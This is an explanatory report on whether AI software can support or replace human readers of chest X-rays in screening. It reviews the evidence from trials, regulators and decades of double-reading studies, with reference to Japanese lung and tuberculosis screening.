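ChestLink, software from the Lithuanian company Oxipit that can report some chest films without a radiologist, received a CE mark in April 2022. A medical device needs this certificate for sale in the European Union, and Fischer (2022), in *Oxipit scores CE Mark for first autonomous AI application, ChestLink*, reported that 32 European countries accept the mark. ChestLink may issue a final report only when it classifies a film as showing no abnormality with high confidence, and a radiologist reads all other films. The imaging company Sectra now owns ChestLink and completed its purchase of Oxipit in April 2026, according to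 Sectra's *Oxipit*.

Oxipit said ChestLink would automate 15% to 40% of a department's daily reporting. Among ChestLink's users, the closest to a screening programme is a polyclinic in Kaunas, Lithuania. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes the clinic using it in check-ups for employees, drivers and people going to work abroad.

Other countries are stricter. Nash and colleagues report that autonomous reporting is illegal in the UK because radiation rules require a human to sign off every report. They also cite a survey in which 80% of respondents supported AI in radiology but only 5% supported letting it work alone. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration cleared DeepHealth's chest software in September 2026 as a detection aid, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Clears Chest X-ray Solution from DeepHealth* (2026). Aidoc's First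 Read goes further and drafts preliminary chest reports, but it has only a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up the agency's review and does not allow sales, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts Radiology Reports* (2026).

Unlike ChestLink, the six tuberculosis products can refer people for testing as well as clear them to go home, but they check only for tuberculosis. WHO's approval guides governments and donors, but national regulators still decide what clinics may use.

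### A miss that leaves no record

Opponents of autonomous reading reply that nobody would know when it went wrong. When two readers disagree, the disagreement is recorded and someone can review it. Hospitals with one reader can still audit that person's reports. Topff, Steltenpool and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted double reading of chest radiographs*, compared software findings with the written reports and found lesions that Dutch radiologists had overlooked. If no person has read the film, there is no radiologist's report to compare with the software's findings.

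The programme in Delhi offered sputum tests to the people the software flagged. About 150,000 others went home without one, so nobody knows how many of them had tuberculosis.

Nash and colleagues, who favour autonomous reporting in principle, accept this objection. They say programmes can't rely on doctors to report harm, because so few reports arrive. They suggest that radiologists re-read a random sample of the films the software has cleared. This would soon expose a serious breakdown, but it is a weak check on rare misses. If one cleared film in 1,000 is abnormal, about the rate in Moscow, a radiologist who re-reads 1,000 of them has more than a one-in-three chance of finding no abnormal films, even without overlooking any. A programme would need something like 10,000 re-reads to notice that a software update had doubled the rate.

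Programmes could also match cleared films against later cancer diagnoses, since the images stay in the archive, but the results might take years. A more cautious design avoids this difficulty by having at least one radiologist read every image. The Swedish breast screening trial MASAI, for example, used software to decide whether one radiologist or two should read each mammogram.

The objection also applies to a lone human reader, whose misses also go unnoticed until someone falls ill or audits the work. It is therefore strongest in a country like Japan, where autonomous reading would replace two human reads, and hardly applies in a Lesotho village where no radiologist would have seen the film.

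## The case for keeping software as an aid, or waiting

Some doctors and public bodies would not let software clear films or replace a reader. Some doubt that finding more on a chest film does people much good. Others point out that earlier detection software spread through American breast clinics before anyone had shown that it helped. Some would still let a doctor use software as an aid, because a person would make every decision.

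### Whether finding more saves lives

Small studies in the 1970s and 1980s found that chest X-ray screening did not reduce lung cancer deaths, but some had design flaws, according to AuntMinnie's *JAMA study confirms ineffectiveness of x-ray chest screening*. The much larger Prostate, Lung, Colorectal, and Ovarian (PLCO) trial in the United States enrolled 154,901 people aged 55 to 74 between 1993 and 2001. It offered a random half of them a chest radiograph every year for four years, while the other half had their usual care. Oken, Hocking and colleagues reported in *Screening by chest radiograph and lung cancer mortality* (2011) that after up to 13 years, 1,213 people in the screened group and 1,230 in the other had died of lung cancer. The groups were almost the same size, and a difference of 17 deaths could easily be due to chance.

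Poor attendance doesn't explain the result. About 87% of the people offered screening had the first film, at least 79% came in each later year, and only 11% of the comparison group had screening films. The stage of the cancers, meaning how far they had spread at diagnosis, was also similar in the two groups, although screening ought to catch cancers earlier.

In the National Lung Screening Trial (NLST), lung cancer mortality was 20% lower with low-dose CT than with chest radiographs, according to MDedge's *PLCO Trial* (2011). NLST had no unscreened group, but PLCO partly makes up for that. Among PLCO participants who would have qualified for NLST, lung cancer mortality over six years was 6% lower with yearly films than without, a difference that could be due to chance. CT would therefore probably keep most of its advantage if it were compared with no screening. *New trend in artificial intelligence-based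 assistive technology for thoracic imaging* cites NLST and a later Dutch-Belgian trial as evidence that CT may save lives among heavy smokers.

A sceptic can argue that a second reader, human or software, can find only what is visible on the film, and much of what CT would show is not. A health service might then do better to spend its lung cancer money on CT scans for heavy smokers than on closer reading of everyone's chest films.

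Supporters of a second read can answer that PLCO's result is compatible with anything from 13% fewer deaths to 22% more. First readers in Ishikawa caught only 59% of the lesions that the two-doctor system flagged. If PLCO's readers missed as large a share, better reading might have found some cancers earlier, but nobody knows whether that would have saved lives.

Much chest X-ray screening will continue whatever anyone concludes about lung cancer. PLCO did not study screening for tuberculosis, and Japanese law still makes the chest film part of workplace check-ups. Somebody has to read each film, and a doctor who overlooks a visible tumour has let that patient down even if screening makes no difference on average.

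This is a good reason to read the films competently, but a weaker one to spend more on finding nodules, because each extra nodule leads to a CT scan and sometimes a biopsy. The tuberculosis argument also depends on software that detects tuberculosis, and Tochigi has switched that function off.

PLCO is also a weak argument for keeping two human readers. If finding more cancers on film saves few lives, a programme loses little by dropping the second reader, whether or not it buys software. The trial therefore counts against adding software to find more cancers, but hardly against using it to reduce readers' work.

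### An earlier generation of software

The United States approved computer-aided detection, an early form of assisted reading, for mammograms in 1998. Radiologists used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms in 2001. Medicare, the public insurer for older people, raised its payments for assisted reads in 2002, and by 2008 radiologists were using the software on 74% of Medicare patients' screening mammograms. Lehman, Wellman and colleagues (2015), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection*, put the cost of computer-aided detection at over $400 million a year.

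In 2007 Joshua Fenton of the University of California, Davis, and colleagues published a study of the software in ordinary practice at 43 centres. At the seven that introduced it, the share of women recalled rose from 10.1% to 13.2%, and biopsies rose by about a fifth. Radiologists found 4.20 cancers per 1,000 mammograms with the software and 4.15 before it. Those centres had only 156 cancers after the change, so the study could have missed a modest benefit. Fenton regretted that the software had "proliferated so widely before we are certain of its benefits" (Health Imaging, *Study questions value of CAD for mammography*).

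A year later an English trial called CADET II gave a more favourable result, which Gilbert and colleagues published as *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008). To test whether one reader with software could match two readers without it, they had the mammograms of about 28,000 women read both ways. Double reading found 199 cancers and single reading with software found 198. The recall rate was slightly higher with the software, at 3.9% against 3.4%.

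Lehman's group then examined 625,625 digital mammograms that 271 American radiologists had read between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without, and specificity was nearly the same. Radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 women either way. The only increase with the software was in detection of ductal carcinoma in situ, abnormal cells still confined to the milk ducts that in many cases would never become dangerous.

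Lehman and colleagues also analyzed 107 radiologists who had read images both with and without the software. These radiologists had a sensitivity of 83.3% with it and 89.6% without it. Lehman's group advised caution about this result because it came from a subgroup. Radiologists may pay less attention to areas that the software leaves unmarked.

The American studies compared a reader who had software with one who did not, while CADET II compared an assisted reader with two readers. Because CADET II had no group with a single unaided reader, it can't show how much the software contributed. A very good reader might have come close to matching two without any help.

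Each of CADET II's readers had at least six years' experience and read more than 5,000 mammograms a year, according to Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012) in *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. These readers recalled far fewer women than the American radiologists did, which suggests they were better at dismissing false marks. CADET II also had a stronger design, because each woman's mammogram went through both procedures, while the American researchers mostly compared different women at different clinics.

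The English result is still less certain than the totals of 199 and 198 cancers make it look. Azavedo's review reports that both methods found the same 170 cancers. Double reading found another 29, and single reading with software another 28. The trial calculated sensitivity from these 227 cancers, which excluded any that both methods missed. The margin of error also allowed for a difference in sensitivity of about seven percentage points in either direction. The reviewers found three other studies that made the same comparison, rated all three as low quality, and concluded that the evidence was insufficient.

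People specified the image features that older systems used, such as the shape or density of a lump, whereas today's networks learn them from examples (Jiménez-Gaona, Rodríguez-Álvarez and Lakshminarayanan, 2020, *Deep Learning Based Computer-Aided Systems for Breast Cancer Imaging*). The old mammography software made about two false marks per examination, while recent chest programs average well under one per film.

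Newer software may therefore succeed where the older software failed. But the older programs had also done well on selected mammograms in the laboratory, and Lehman and colleagues point out that this did not lead to more cancers found in clinics. The history also complicates the case for keeping software as an aid, because the disappointing American results came from assisted reading, while the one favourable trial tested software as a replacement for the second reader.

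### Trials of assisted chest reading

Assisted reading of chest films has stronger evidence, mostly from one randomised trial. Nam, Hwang and colleagues studied 10,476 people at a Korean health-screening centre (*AI Improves Nodule Detection on Chest Radiographs in a Health Screening Population*, 2023). One of three radiologists, with 13 to 36 years' experience, read each film. The radiologist could consult the software's results for a randomly chosen half of the people.

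The researchers counted the people in whom radiologists reported a nodule large enough to need follow-up and a CT scan within three months confirmed it. There were 31 in the software group and 13 in the other, or about one more such nodule for every 290 films read with software. The radiologists detected cancerous nodules in eight people when they used the software and in none when they did not. Each group had 56 false referrals, so the extra detections did not come with more needless follow-up.

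The trial took place in ordinary screening, not on selected films. RSNA's *AI Improves Lung Nodule Detection on Chest X-rays* (2023), a press release from the society that published the trial, reports that only 11% of the participants had ever smoked. AuntMinnie's *AI-based CAD algorithm shows value in 'real-world' setting* describes an editorial in which the radiologist William Auffermann noted that 1.1% of the films had important nodules, compared with nearly half in some earlier studies. That would be about 115 people. The radiologists found the nodules of only 44 across the two groups, so they missed most of the nodules even with software available for half the films.

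The trial involved one centre and one product, and its result of eight cancers against none rests on a small count. The researchers did not measure survival, so PLCO's question remains open. The effect on reading time is also unclear, according to AJMC's *Randomized Prospective Trial Suggests AI Improves Lung Cancer Screening*. The trial compared an assisted radiologist with an unassisted one, so it doesn't show whether one assisted doctor would do as well as two in a Japanese programme.

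A 2026 study at the Technical University of Munich was less encouraging. Five radiologists with one to six years' experience read the films of 1,200 patients five times, at two-week intervals, once unaided and once with each of four commercial products. Three of the five read faster with software, by 6 to 17 seconds per case, and four felt more confident. None of the products consistently made them more accurate, according to EMJ's *AI Speeds Chest X-Ray Reading Without Improving Accuracy*. With some products, certain radiologists became less accurate on lung nodules and on fluid around the lungs because they raised more false alarms.

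Nam's team confirmed nodules with CT, while the Munich team relied on the hospital's final reports, with CT findings where available, so a real nodule that the report had missed could count as a false alarm. The Munich readers were also much less experienced and had to look for five kinds of abnormality. Nam's result is the better guide to screening, but the Munich study is a good reason to repeat the trial elsewhere with other products.

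Software may help trainees and qualified radiologists in different ways. In *AI-based improvement in lung cancer detection on chest radiographs*, Yoo, Lee and colleagues had eight doctors read 519 films from NLST, first without software and then with it at least four weeks later. With software, trainees recommended a CT scan for 70% of visible cancers, up from 55%. Qualified radiologists recommended a scan for 11.7% of people without cancer, down from 16.4%.

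*Validation of a Deep Learning Algorithm for the Detection of Malignant Pulmonary* (Yoo, Kim and colleagues, 2020) supports keeping a person in charge. Software working alone on films from 5,485 NLST participants caught 94% of cancerous nodules, but only 3% of its positive results were cancer. A programme that acted on every positive result would therefore send more than 30 people for tests for each cancer found. At the time, Yoo worked for Lunit, whose software the readers used in the 519-film study.

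Doctors who are not radiologists may gain the most from the software. In *Nonradiology Health Care Professionals Significantly Benefit From AI Assistance in Emergency-Related Chest*, sensitivity for nodules that needed a CT scan rose by 32% among trainees from other specialties and by 1% among radiology trainees. These were emergency films, but the result suggests that software could help the less specialised first readers in Japanese screening more than it helps the experts.

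Other favourable results come from tests that used archived films and involved the manufacturer. Bettinger, Lenczner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of the Performance of an Artificial Intelligence (AI) Algorithm in Detecting*, reported a large gain in accuracy for nine readers, and some of the team worked for the software's maker, AZmed. Consultants to another manufacturer, Gleamer, helped run a study in which sensitivity rose for both radiologists and trainees, according to AuntMinnie's *AI improves x-ray reads for rads with varying experience*. At least 31 of the 34 studies of chest nodule software in *A Systematic Review* were retrospective, meaning they used existing films.

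### Advice to wait

England's National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises the National Health Service on which treatments and technologies to use, considered 13 chest X-ray products for adults referred by their family doctor for suspected lung cancer. One of them, ChestLink, is allowed to issue some reports on its own elsewhere in Europe. NICE concluded that these products should not guide clinical decisions until there is more evidence. Hospitals that already use them may continue only if they evaluate them properly and a clinician reviews the X-rays.

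NICE found no evidence on whether a clinician with software is more accurate than one without it in patients who have symptoms or other reasons for concern. It wants to know how many more CT scans the software would cause, whether it saves reading time, how often it fails to process a film, and how well it works for people whose chests are hard to X-ray, such as those with a curved spine. The guidance doesn't directly cover screening, but a screening programme would need answers to most of the same questions.

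NICE last reviewed the guidance in February 2025 and left the recommendations in place. By then the government had set up a £21 million fund for diagnostic AI, with chest X-rays as one of its priorities, and planned for funded hospitals to evaluate the software as they used it. English hospitals are therefore trying the software while the official advice is not to rely on it.

NICE had hoped for answers from the LungIMPACT trial. *AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for 93,326 X-rays at five NHS trusts. On randomly chosen days, the software moved suspicious X-rays up the queue. The median time to a report fell from 47 hours to 34, but patients did not get a CT scan, a diagnosis or treatment significantly sooner. "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next," Woznitza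 told Clinical Services Journal, in *AI-driven technology does not speed up lung cancer diagnosis*.

The trial left NICE's main question about accuracy unanswered because readers could see the software's marks throughout the study, but it showed a possible weakness of assisted reading. Of the 558 patients with lung cancer, 53 had films that the software classed as abnormal and the human reader reported as normal. These patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days for those whose films both had found abnormal. The software may have marked something other than the cancer, and Woznitza and colleagues knew of only a few definite errors by the human readers. Still, an aid helps only if the reader acts on its marks, which is a reason to send disputed marks to a third reader, as Tochigi does.

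Fenton argued for a stricter rule than NICE's. In a commentary on Lehman's results, adapted by MDedge, Fenton said that Congress should end Medicare payments for the mammography software. Fenton also said that society should not invest heavily in new medical technology until large studies show that it works in practice and is worth the cost. The American experience supports this, since radiologists adopted the software quickly once Medicare paid more for it and were still using it widely a decade later.

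How long a programme would have to wait depends on whether it wants evidence about deaths or about cancers found. PLCO's researchers published their results on deaths 18 years after the trial began, and any software under test would be long out of date by then. Counting cancers would be quicker, but at the rate Tochigi's municipal screening found them in 2023, a trial would need about 280,000 people to find as many as CADET II did. Even with that many cancers, CADET II could not rule out a loss of sensitivity of seven percentage points.

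A trial like Nam's is much more manageable. Tochigi takes less than a month to screen as many people as that trial enrolled, though arranging the CT scans would take longer. Japan's health ministry must reach a conclusion on single reading in 2027. That may leave time to test whether software helps one doctor, but probably not to prove that it can replace a second.

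## How much a second human read adds

Japan's health ministry needs to know what the second doctor contributes before it can judge whether one doctor is enough or whether software could replace the other. Researchers have measured this since the 1940s, first in tuberculosis surveys and later in cancer screening. A second reader usually finds something more, but how much more depends on the images, the readers and what happens when they disagree.

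### The tuberculosis surveys

Double reading came out of a test of X-ray equipment. After the Second World War, the US Veterans Administration wanted to know which of four kinds of chest X-ray, from 35-millimetre miniatures to full-size film, was best for finding tuberculosis. Birkelo, Chamberlain and colleagues took all four kinds of everyone in one veterans' institution, about 1,250 people. Five experts agreed on terms beforehand, then read each set independently. Two to three months later, they read the full-size films again.

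Readings varied more between experts than between kinds of picture. According to Yerushalmy (1947), in *Statistical Problems in Assessing Methods of Medical Diagnosis*, one expert called 50 of the 1,256 full-size films positive and another called 100. A third expert found signs of tuberculosis on 59 full-size films and missed 24% to 30% of those cases on the other kinds of picture. The kind of picture may explain little of that gap, because his first reading of the full-size films also missed 22% of those he called positive on his second reading.

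Birkelo's team recommended that at least two people read every survey film independently. Garland (1949) followed up the work in *On the scientific evaluation of diagnostic procedures*. Lysen (2023), in the history *Errors and fallibility in radiology*, summarises the reports as showing that readers differed from each other in about 30% of cases and from themselves in about 20%. These percentages presumably describe films on which somebody saw disease rather than all films, because if no reader calls more than 100 of 1,256 films positive, two readers can disagree on at most 16% of them.

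In 1950 Yerushalmy showed that a second independent reading reduced errors, and argued that it would pay for itself because missing a case costs more than reading the film again. Later studies in several countries mostly agreed, but few programmes adopted the practice. In 1955 two British radiologists complained in *The Lancet* that their country still neglected second readings. Lysen suggests that the extra work deterred people, and that radiologists did not want cheaper readers without medical degrees to do it.

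Enterline and Kordan's *A Controlled Evaluation of Mass Surveys for Tuberculosis and Heart Disease* reports a second reading of 208,555 miniature films from surveys in Los Angeles and Dallas. Doctors re-read the films three to five years later. Neither the first readers nor the second were radiologists, but all had training in spotting tuberculosis. They flagged 3,974 films at both readings, 3,670 only at the first and 3,638 only at the second. The two readings therefore agreed on just over a third of the films that either had flagged.

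A radiologist then reviewed the disputed films and judged 2,772 of those flagged only in the second reading to be abnormal. The review left out 379 films because nobody could read the patient's name. If the films that both readings flagged also count as abnormal, a second reader would have raised the total from 7,153 to 9,925, or by 39%. Only 973 of the added films looked like tuberculosis, and about half showed an enlarged heart or another cardiovascular change. The radiologist knew that one doctor had already called each film positive, which may have encouraged agreement.

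Enterline and Kordan used the missed cases to study whether detection helped people. People flagged only by the first reading were offered follow-up, while those flagged only by the second had received a letter saying that their film appeared satisfactory. Among people with signs of tuberculosis, 3.1% of the first group and 4.7% of the second died over the next two and a half to four and a half years, after adjustment for age, sex and race. The researchers considered this fairly conclusive, but the evidence seems weaker than that because only one of the 97 deaths was from tuberculosis and nearly two-thirds were from heart and circulatory disease. Follow-up may have led doctors to find other illnesses, or the groups may have differed in ways the adjustment did not capture.

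### What two independent readers should find

Simple probability gives a benchmark for two readers under the OR rule. Call the first reader's sensitivity *s*₁ and the second's *s*₂. The first misses a share 1 − *s*₁ of diseased people. If the readers' errors are independent, the second is no likelier to miss a lesion because the first has missed it, so the two together miss (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂). Everyone else with the disease gets a positive result:

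combined sensitivity = 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂)

A healthy person gets a negative result only if both readers clear the film. With specificities *p*₁ and *p*₂:

combined specificity = *p*₁ × *p*₂

In Quekel and colleagues' Dutch experiment with 100 chest films, published in 2001, single readers had a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92%. If two readers' errors were independent, their combined sensitivity would be 55% (1 − 0.67 × 0.67) and their specificity 85% (0.92 × 0.92). The actual figures were 46% and 87%. The second reader caught only about a fifth of the cancers that the first missed, rather than the expected third.

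The shortfall arises because some lesions are harder to see than others. A tumour behind the heart that one doctor overlooks is likely to escape the next doctor too. Suppose each lesion has its own probability *m* of escaping a reader. Two readers both miss it with probability *m*², and over all lesions:

share missed by both = (average *m*)² + variance of *m*

Unless every lesion is equally hard to find, the variance is above zero and the OR rule detects fewer lesions than the simple formula predicts. Specificity fell less than expected in the Dutch experiment for the same reason: some healthy chests have a shadow that both readers mistake for a lesion, and two false alarms on one film count as one.

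In Yerushalmy's 1947 study, five readers read four kinds of picture of each person, giving 20 readings per person. He counted the 62 people with at least 11 positive readings as positive. A single miss rate for all 62 could not explain the results, because 21 of them had all 20 readings positive. He got a reasonable fit by assuming that readers never missed those 21 and missed the other 41 about 27.6% of the time, which gives an average miss rate of 18%. Under this model, two readers would both miss 5.0% of cases, compared with 3.3% if their misses were independent.

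That example understates how much readers miss, because a lesion that most readers overlooked did not count as a lesion. If the 29 other people with six to ten positive readings also count, average sensitivity on full-size film drops from 81% to 65% for the same readings. Some disease may not show on the film at all. In *Development of an expert-annotated chest X-ray dataset to support AI validation*, six trained readers saw nothing remarkable in 7.6% of 2,040 readings of films from people with laboratory-confirmed tuberculosis. More readers would catch some of those cases, but not the ones where the film shows no disease.

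Geijer and Geijer list several other experiments with sensitivity figures for one reader and for two. The third column below shows the result of applying the simple formula to the single-reader figures.

| Images | One reader's sensitivity | Two readers, if independent | Two readers, observed | Specificity, one reader and two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest films, lung cancer (Netherlands, 2001) | 33% | 55% | 46% | 92%, 87% |
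| Chest CT, nodules (Germany, 2004) | 54% | 79% | 67% | not given |
| Chest CT, nodules (Germany, 2005) | 64% | 87% | 79% | not given |
| Chest CT, nodules (United States, 2005) | 50% | 75% | 63% | not given |
| Breast MRI (United Kingdom, 2005) | 80% | 96% | 91% | 88%, 81% |
| Barium X-rays of the bowel (Canada, 1990) | 68% | 90% | 82% | 96%, 91% |

In every row, the second reader caught only between about half and 70% as many of the first reader's misses as independence would imply. I would not rely on the exact figures, because both German experiments used scans of nine patients with 457 nodules between them, and the American one used 20 scans. But the pattern holds across quite different images. It also continues with a third reader, who added only eight percentage points in the 2005 German experiment, compared with 15 for the second.

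### Better reading or more suspicion

A reader can find more disease just by calling more films positive, as software does when its threshold is lowered. The OR rule also produces more positive calls, so part of its gain may come from that alone, and a single reader could match that part without a second read.

A standard model of perception gives a rough estimate of how sensitive one reader would be if that reader called more films positive. The model treats the reader's suspicion as a score, and the reader calls a film positive when its score is above some threshold. The scores of healthy and diseased people form two bell curves of equal width. A sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 92% determine the distance between the curves. Lowering the threshold until specificity falls to 87%, the figure for two readers in the Dutch experiment, raises sensitivity to about 44%, compared with the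 46% that two readers achieved.

So a single, more lenient reader could have provided nearly all of the second reader's apparent contribution. For the barium X-rays, the same calculation gives a sensitivity of 81% for a lenient single reader, compared with 82% for two readers. The second reader adds more in breast MRI, where the figures are 87% and 91%. The curves may not have the assumed shape, and telling a doctor to be a little more suspicious may not produce consistent results. Still, comparing sensitivity alone makes double reading look much more valuable than it is.

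The benefit of a second read can depend on how disagreements are resolved. In a 1978 experiment that Geijer and Geijer describe, Hessel and colleagues had eight radiologists read 100 chest films independently, then combined their verdicts in various ways. The most effective method was to let a third radiologist, who didn't know what the dispute was about, cast the deciding vote. This cut errors by 37% and raised the number of correct readings by 18%. If every reading was either right or wrong, then a single radiologist was right about 67% of the time and the panel about 79%. The method also raised the cost of each correct reading by 19%.

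A blind vote can lower sensitivity in screening, though. If each of three independent readers finds a lesion with probability *s*, the majority finds it with probability *s*²(3 − 2*s*), which is higher than *s* only if *s* is above one half. At the Dutch readers' sensitivity of 33%, a majority vote would find about 25% of cancers, while specificity would rise to 98%. When most readers miss a faint tumour, the one who sees it is outvoted. An arbitrator who knows where to look has a better chance of recognising it, which is a good reason for Japanese committees to compare a disputed shadow with earlier films instead of counting votes.

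Arbitration adds fairly little work because few films need it. In Los Angeles and Dallas, the readings disagreed on 3.5% of films. But arbitration does not always keep recalls down. One reader would have recalled 3.7% of people there, and two readers under the OR rule would have recalled 5.4%. Arbitration by a radiologist would have lowered that only to about 4.8%, because the radiologist upheld around 86% of the disputed findings.

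Disputes can be far more common where the disease is hard to define on a film. *Approaches and processes for paediatric chest X-ray classification* describes a trial of tuberculosis treatment for children in which two experts disagreed on 36% of 1,134 films, which a third reader then settled. A programme with that many disputes would pay for about 2.4 readings per film instead of two.

A reader's degree of suspicion also contains information that a yes-or-no verdict leaves out. AuntMinnieEurope's *CAD can't outpoint second human reader in chest radiography* describes an experiment in which researchers paired 12 observers in every possible combination and averaged their scores for each suspicious spot. Averaging means one reader's strong suspicion can outweigh another's mild doubt, which isn't possible in screening programmes that record only a category for each film.

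### Double reading of mammograms and CT scans

Breast screening has much more evidence from real programmes. When Dinnes, Moss and colleagues reviewed double reading in *Effectiveness and cost-effectiveness of double reading of mammograms in breast cancer screening*, about half of the countries that screened with mammography had adopted it. They estimated from ten cohort studies that a second reader finds 3 to 11 more cancers for every 10,000 women, or one more for every 900 to 3,300 second reads, approximately.

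The effect on recalls depended on how the programme handled disagreements. Programmes that used consensus or arbitration found more cancers and recalled fewer women. A single reader can't do both by changing their threshold for recall, so this is stronger evidence that the second reader improves accuracy. Dinnes and colleagues thought the benefit might be greatest where the readers were less experienced or had different strengths.

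How much a second read adds seems to depend on the readers' experience. Radiologist Daniel Kopans examined 183,585 mammograms at Massachusetts General Hospital, where experienced readers had begun double reading. He found that double reading raised detection by 2.5% with only slightly more recalls, according to Diagnostic Imaging. In other studies, the increase has ranged from 2% to 15%.

Finding more cancers with a second reader may not always benefit patients. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues studied a year of English breast screening, covering 805,206 women at 33 centres. AuntMinnie's *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening* quotes their concern that second readers may detect more ductal carcinoma in situ, some of which would never have harmed the woman. They could not tell from detection figures alone how many of the extra detections were useful.

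In breast MRI, the effect of double reading depends on its purpose. The British experiment in the table gained sensitivity and lost specificity. At a centre elsewhere that adopted double reading to avoid unnecessary biopsies, the share of scans called abnormal fell from 17.7% to 14.5%, according to AuntMinnie's *MRI double reading can reduce unnecessary biopsies*. The share of biopsies that found cancer rose from 14% to 23%, but this could be chance, since there were only about 70 biopsies in each period.

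CT screening for lung cancer gives the least encouraging result. In the Dutch-Belgian NELSON trial, an experienced second reader at a central site checked the scans of 7,557 people, knowing the first reader's findings. When the two readers disagreed, they tried to reach a consensus, and a third radiologist decided if they couldn't. Wang and colleagues later compared the results with cancers diagnosed within two years. The second read found 19% more nodules but only 2.7% more people with cancer, and raised recalls by 0.2%, according to Health Imaging's *Radiology*.

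The extra nodules mostly did not matter because each person's result depended on their most suspicious nodule, which first readers rarely missed. Wang's group reported one extra early cancer for 7,557 second reads, or about 253 working days for a radiologist. They advised against double reading in a programme like theirs, which measured nodules with partly automated software. The trial had too few cancers to rule out a larger benefit, and the researchers estimated that a firm answer would require more than 80,000 participants.

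This result does not transfer directly to chest films. CT shows the lungs without the ribs and heart overlapping them, so a single reader already sees most of the nodules that matter. On a plain film, the first reader misses more nodules, which leaves more for the second to find, but many of them are hidden from both readers. In the experiments that counted every nodule on CT, the second reader's additional findings also included some that would not have changed the patient's outcome.

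### Why a disagreement is not a missed disease

Hospitals often judge double reading by the discrepancy rate, the share of reports a second reader disagrees with. Geijer and Geijer reviewed 46 studies, excluding any that covered only mammography or screening, and found rates of significant discrepancies from 0.4% to 22%. The lowest rate came from specialists checking 1,081 emergency head scans, and the highest from a children's hospital re-reading 773 cases referred by other hospitals. The referred cases were more complicated to begin with, so the rates depend more on which cases get a second read than on the quality of the first read.

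When the two readers disagree, the second may be the one who is wrong. Many of these studies treated the specialist's report as the correct answer, so they counted every disagreement as an error by the first reader. Where researchers had better evidence, the specialist was usually right. At the children's hospital, the second reading was more accurate in 90% of cases with a known final diagnosis. In a French study of injured patients, second readers found overlooked injuries in 85 people but missed injuries themselves in 14.

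Many disagreements also make no difference to the patient. When American radiologists re-read the abdominal scans of 512 injured patients, they disagreed with 30% of the reports but changed the care of only 2.3% of patients.

Readers may differ because they have different jobs. In Kenya's 2016 tuberculosis survey, clinical officers in the field were told to flag anything doubtful for a sputum test. Radiologists later called half of the flagged films normal, according to *If not TB, what could it be*. Because the officers were following the survey's instructions, these disagreements should not be counted as errors. The radiologists also agreed only moderately with one another.

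The discrepancy rate can also understate errors, because it leaves out findings that both readers miss. Two doctors with the same training and blind spots would rarely disagree, so they would look more reliable than they are.

### When a second read is worth having

The number of second reads needed to find one more case is 1 divided by the product of the disease's prevalence and the gain in sensitivity. Tochigi's municipal lung screening found 64 cancers among about 79,000 people in 2023. In the Dutch experiment, 28% of the cancers that two readers found were found only because of the second reader. If the same were true in Tochigi, the second read would account for 18 of the 64 cancers, or one for every 4,400 films, which is about two months' work for one of the service's doctors. If the second reader added only as much as in NELSON, each extra cancer would take about 47,000 reads, or 20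 months' work.

False alarms could be a bigger burden than the second reading itself. In the Dutch experiment, specificity fell by five percentage points, so about 500 more healthy people would be recalled per 10,000 screened. At Tochigi's cancer rate, that would mean more than 200 needless recalls for each extra cancer found. Doctors probably recall fewer people in real screening than in an experiment, so the true number should be lower. The plain OR rule is still hard to justify in lung cancer screening, where a recall leads to a CT scan. It makes more sense for tuberculosis, where a sputum test can settle the diagnosis.

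A second human reader therefore adds most in a programme where single readers miss a good deal, the two readers have different strengths, and somebody competent reviews their disagreements. Inexperienced readers may gain most. The Dutch researcher W. R. Griep argued in 1955 that two inexperienced readers together could do as well as two experienced ones, but his test had only five readers, so the evidence was weak. A programme with one excellent reader and nobody comparable to add has much less to gain. Geijer and Geijer suspect that hospitals would often do better to send images straight to a specialist than to have two generalists read them. In Norwegian hospitals, double reading a third of examinations took up an estimated 20% to 25% of working hours.

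A programme can also choose which films to read twice. *Population Based National Tuberculosis Prevalence Survey among Adults (>15 Years) in Pakistan* reports that in the 2010–2011 survey, a central radiologist re-read every abnormal film and 20% of the normal ones without seeing the first result, and a senior radiologist settled disagreements. Re-reading a fifth of the normal films is enough to estimate how often the first reader misses something, but it finds only about a fifth of the missed cases, so it is more useful for checking the readers than for protecting the people screened.

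Japan could learn a lot from the records that the Cabinet wants the ministry to consider using, by counting the confirmed cancers that only the first reader flagged and those that only the second reader flagged. Even those counts would not exactly predict what would happen if one doctor were removed. The English researchers point out in Radiology Business that a doctor who knows nobody else will look may read differently from one who expects a colleague to catch mistakes.

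## Whether software finds what chest readers miss

Two doctors tend to miss the same faint lesions, so software would be a better partner than another doctor if it missed different ones. Few studies measure this directly. Most report how many lesions the software finds, or how many extra findings it makes after a doctor has read the image. Either number can look good even when the doctor and the software both miss a large share of cancers.

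### Against the first reader in Ishikawa

Yoshida and colleagues came closest to testing substitution. They started with 320,329 examinations, covering 155,503 people, that the Ishikawa service had double read between January 2018 and September 2020. The doctors had referred 2,882 of these for suspected lung cancer. The researchers dropped films that two specialists had read, because those had no ordinary first reader to compare with the software. They also dropped films whose abnormality lay outside the lung and films on which they could not mark the lesion. That left 1,847, nearly all showing a nodule or a larger mass.

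A radiologist who had not seen the software's output drew a box around each lesion, and the service's database showed what the first reader had flagged. The researchers had decided beforehand to call a program no worse than first readers if they could rule out a shortfall of more than five percentage points. All three programs met this standard, marking 62.5% to 77.3% of the lesions, compared with 59.3% for first readers. The results hardly changed when the researchers counted only nodules and masses.

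To measure false alarms, Yoshida and colleagues used 5,784 films that double reading had passed as normal, all from people who showed no chest disease for at least two years afterwards. The programs drew between 0.065 and 0.147 marks per film, compared with 0.002 for first readers. This comparison understates the first readers' false alarms, because when a specialist accepted one, the service referred the person and the film was not classed as normal. They also caution that they could not properly define human false alarms in this set.

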